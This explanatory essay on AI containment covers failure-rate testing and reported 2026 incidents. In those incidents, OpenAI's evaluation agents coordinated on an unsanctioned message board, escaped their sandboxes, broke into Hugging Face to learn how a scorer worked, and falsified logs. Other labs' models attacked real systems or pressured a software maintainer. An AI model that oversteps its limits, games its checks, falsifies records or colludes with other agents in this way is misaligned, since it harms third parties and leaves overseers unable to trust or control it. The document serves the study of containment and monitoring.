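An owner has to name the threat before calling a box reliable. RAND's work on protecting AI research does this for human attackers, matching five levels of security to five levels of attacker. A comparable claim about a box might be that it will contain a system no better at hacking than a professional team, for one year and 50 exchanges, with less than one chance in 1,000 of failure. People can debate and improve a claim that specific much more easily than the claim that a box is "secure".

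The failure rate then has to be tested. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes putting security researchers in the AI's position to see what they can do. If a box fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it survives *n* attempts is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 attempts. An owner would therefore need roughly 3,000 attempts without an escape to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At one attempt a week, that would take one team almost 58 years, or 58 teams about a year. Few developers are likely to pay for that. They could test each barrier separately at much lower cost, and then argue about how far the barriers' failures are related.

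Outsiders should do the testing. Babcock and colleagues quote the security expert Bruce Schneier's observation that anyone can invent a security system they cannot break themselves. They recommend years of review by many independent experts, so they wanted the work to begin long before anyone needed it.

Even 3,000 failed attempts by people would establish a failure rate only against people. That is useful evidence about a system as able as the testers or a little less able, and developers could repeat the tests with each new model. But nobody is able enough to run the test for a superintelligence, so an owner would have to rely on arguments that do not depend on the attacker's ability, such as the mathematics of the one-time pad or a proof about a short list of permitted actions. Those arguments cover a message or a piece of software, but nobody has one that covers the staff.

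## How isolation failed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was trying to keep offline reached the internet, communicated with one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The incident was an unplanned test of how well one kind of box contains existing AI systems.

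### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave each agent (a copy of a model that works by itself over many steps) a program to break into and a sandbox to work in. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but the sandboxes could connect to an internal service that supplied software packages. The company also left out many of its public products' safeguards to see what the models were capable of.

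OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

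The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. By July 19, they had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to OpenAI, none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

The agents did all this to pass a test. Many of them had tasks they could not complete in the prescribed way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but they expected the automated scorer to detect it and fail them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers. Either way, the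 attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they expected and would have accepted the answers they already had.

Many agents recognized that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped because it did not think it should harm real systems, then resumed when a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. A few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

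METR's evidence has limits. Three unpaid investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had also lied.

The agents had found a way to falsify the record of their actions, which left about 7% of the transcripts partly false. METR found only small, obvious trials of this, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. This falsification is still a bad sign for boxing, which depends on trustworthy logs.

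### From late May to July

The trouble began well before July, during training, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the package service | On-call staff traced an alert to the message board and let the evaluation continue |
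| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | The security team opened an incident, and later rebuilt the service |
| July 8 | Got back online and started a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its tests |
| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 19 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Staff investigated a new alert and began to stop the tests |

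The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and most of the other dates come from OpenAI's account. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is scathing about the gap between late May and early July. He points out that the security team acted only when the agents sent so much traffic that the service crashed. That was more than five weeks after the first sighting.

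The delay was too long to be explained by how fast people read. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, but nobody was watching for a replacement, and the agents had one by July 8.

Staff at OpenAI detected the agents' activity at least twice before July without shutting anything down. This weakens the earlier calculation, which gave each escape attempt a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of detection and shutdown, and so a one-in-ten chance of eventual escape. If people act on only a third of what they detect, the 9% becomes 3%, and the chance of eventual escape rises to one in four.

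OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company already had such monitors but was not running them on these tests. An earlier warning would probably have helped, but an alert in June, two weeks before the break-in, did not stop it.

### Other failures disclosed that year

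Several other organisations disclosed that agents had acted outside the limits of a test, and OpenAI reported further cases of its own:

- **OpenAI's long-running model.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour getting past its sandbox so that it could post a research result on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards, and later restored limited access.
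- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had instructions saying that they were offline, but somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake.
- **OpenAI's models at Irregular.** In August, OpenAI (2026) reported a similar mistake at Irregular, the outside testing company that was also involved in Anthropic's incidents. A model broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target.
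- **The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).** AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so it does not regard this as an escape from a sandbox.
- **Xbow.** This security-testing company forgot to switch on its guardrails during a laboratory test in late 2025, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Its agent broke into a system and went on to explore the target's internal messages and cloud accounts.

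Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed either. The incidents occurred in six of the runs, or about one in 23,500. A few hundred trials of a box would almost certainly not reveal a failure that rare, even though it should be expected several times in a test programme as large as Anthropic's.

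The rate can also be far higher. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. But they suggest that a failure rate measured in one environment is a poor guide to the rate in another.

The case of the long-running model shows how hard it is to undo an escape. The model had found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to report this only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to post their results publicly under the benchmark's rules, and the model did so. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the idea. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI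 could not have taken back a dangerous idea either.

### What the thought experiment got wrong

The usual story of an AI that talks its way past a guard has little in common with what happened at OpenAI.

| | Thought experiment | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | One | About 1,200 on one message board |
| Persuasion | The system persuades its gatekeeper | Agents persuaded one another, and no person agreed to release them |
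| Ability | Superhuman | Very good at hacking, but well short of superintelligence |
| Aim | To be free | To get a passing score |
| Course of events | One escape | Weeks of activity that staff missed or misunderstood |

The number of agents probably mattered most. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, about two out of 20,000 agents that cannot communicate will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 86%. If the agents share a message board, one success can be enough for all of them to escape. An owner who tests a box against a single copy of a model will badly underestimate the risk of running thousands of copies.

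Cooperation also allowed experiments that a lone agent would have had no reason to try. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the others. Some acted as recruiters and put pressure on agents close to the end of their runs. Training every member of staff to resist manipulation would have been no defence against this, because both the recruiters and the agents they pressured were inside the box.

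In AISI's tests, an agent tried to manipulate the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and that a more capable agent might have succeeded.

None of these accounts describes an agent that wanted freedom for its own sake. Anthropic says that Claude did not try to escape its test environment or copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's agents got out as a step towards a better score. The evidence shows that a box can fail without the agent having a more dangerous aim. It does not rule out such aims, however, because METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

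### Bad test environments or bad behaviour

One reading of these events is that people built the test environments badly. They left connections open, switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks and did not watch closely enough. This explains the incidents at Irregular very well. The models had instructions to attack a simulated target, false information about where they were, and a connection nobody knew about. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures to give a model the right goals and habits.

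OpenAI's tests after the incident give some support to the same reading. The company measured how often a model would compromise its infrastructure during the same kind of task. With no change to the model itself, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent started the main message board.

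The other reading is that the systems knowingly crossed a limit to pursue a goal. Configuration alone does not explain why agents described the attack on Hugging Face as unauthorized and then joined it, or why OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for a way out of its sandbox when earlier models had given up. AISI had misconfigured some of its tasks so that they seemed impossible, but in other runs the agent broke the limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

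Anthropic's three models had the same false information but behaved differently, which the open connection cannot explain. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that what it was about to do would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was a simulation and published malicious software, which ran on fifteen real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic hopes this means that newer models behave better, but admits that three isolated incidents cannot establish a trend.

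Anthropic later moved towards the second reading. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. This explanation seems right, because poor configuration gave the models an opportunity in every case, but at OpenAI the agents also had to break through a barrier and ignore their own objections. Better sandboxes would not correct that behaviour, which could recur if a sandbox had another gap.

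### Software sandboxes, not air gaps

All of these failures involved software sandboxes or test networks on machines connected to other machines. None involved an air-gapped computer or a shielded room. OpenAI's agents started from a connection that the company had given them for convenience, which an air gap would have removed. The incidents are strong evidence against relying on a sandbox, but only indirect evidence about stronger forms of isolation.

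Some of these lessons also apply to air-gapped systems. People at Irregular believed that machines were offline when they were not, and the owner of an air-gapped machine can make the same mistake if nobody checks. Staff at an air-gapped site could also see a warning and let the work continue. An air gap would not stop agents on the same isolated network from setting up a message board, and a box large enough for AI research might hold thousands of agents.

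The tests were also unusual because the testers asked the models to hack and removed safeguards that would normally discourage it. An AI that designs turbine alloys has less reason to look for weaknesses in its surroundings, though OpenAI's long-running model was doing ordinary AI research when it got past its sandbox.

The public record depends on what organisations look for and choose to disclose. Green notes that outside investigators were still finding traces of agent activity on public websites in September.

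### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised stronger isolation, better monitoring and different training. It is building its sandboxes so that a failure in one service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. In training, it wants to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them.

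The change that best fits the events of May and June is that staff who receive the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule. Half an hour is probably fast enough for an incident like this one, in which the new message board took a few hours to attract its first 50 agents. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would also help against faster systems.

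Anthropic paused some of its training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). AISI stopped its tests about an hour after it noticed unusual traffic, but the agents had by then been active for up to three days. It will now require researchers to justify internet access for each evaluation.

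OpenAI's isolation failed again in September, in an early test of the company's new measures. This time, Green reports, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after catching an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot.
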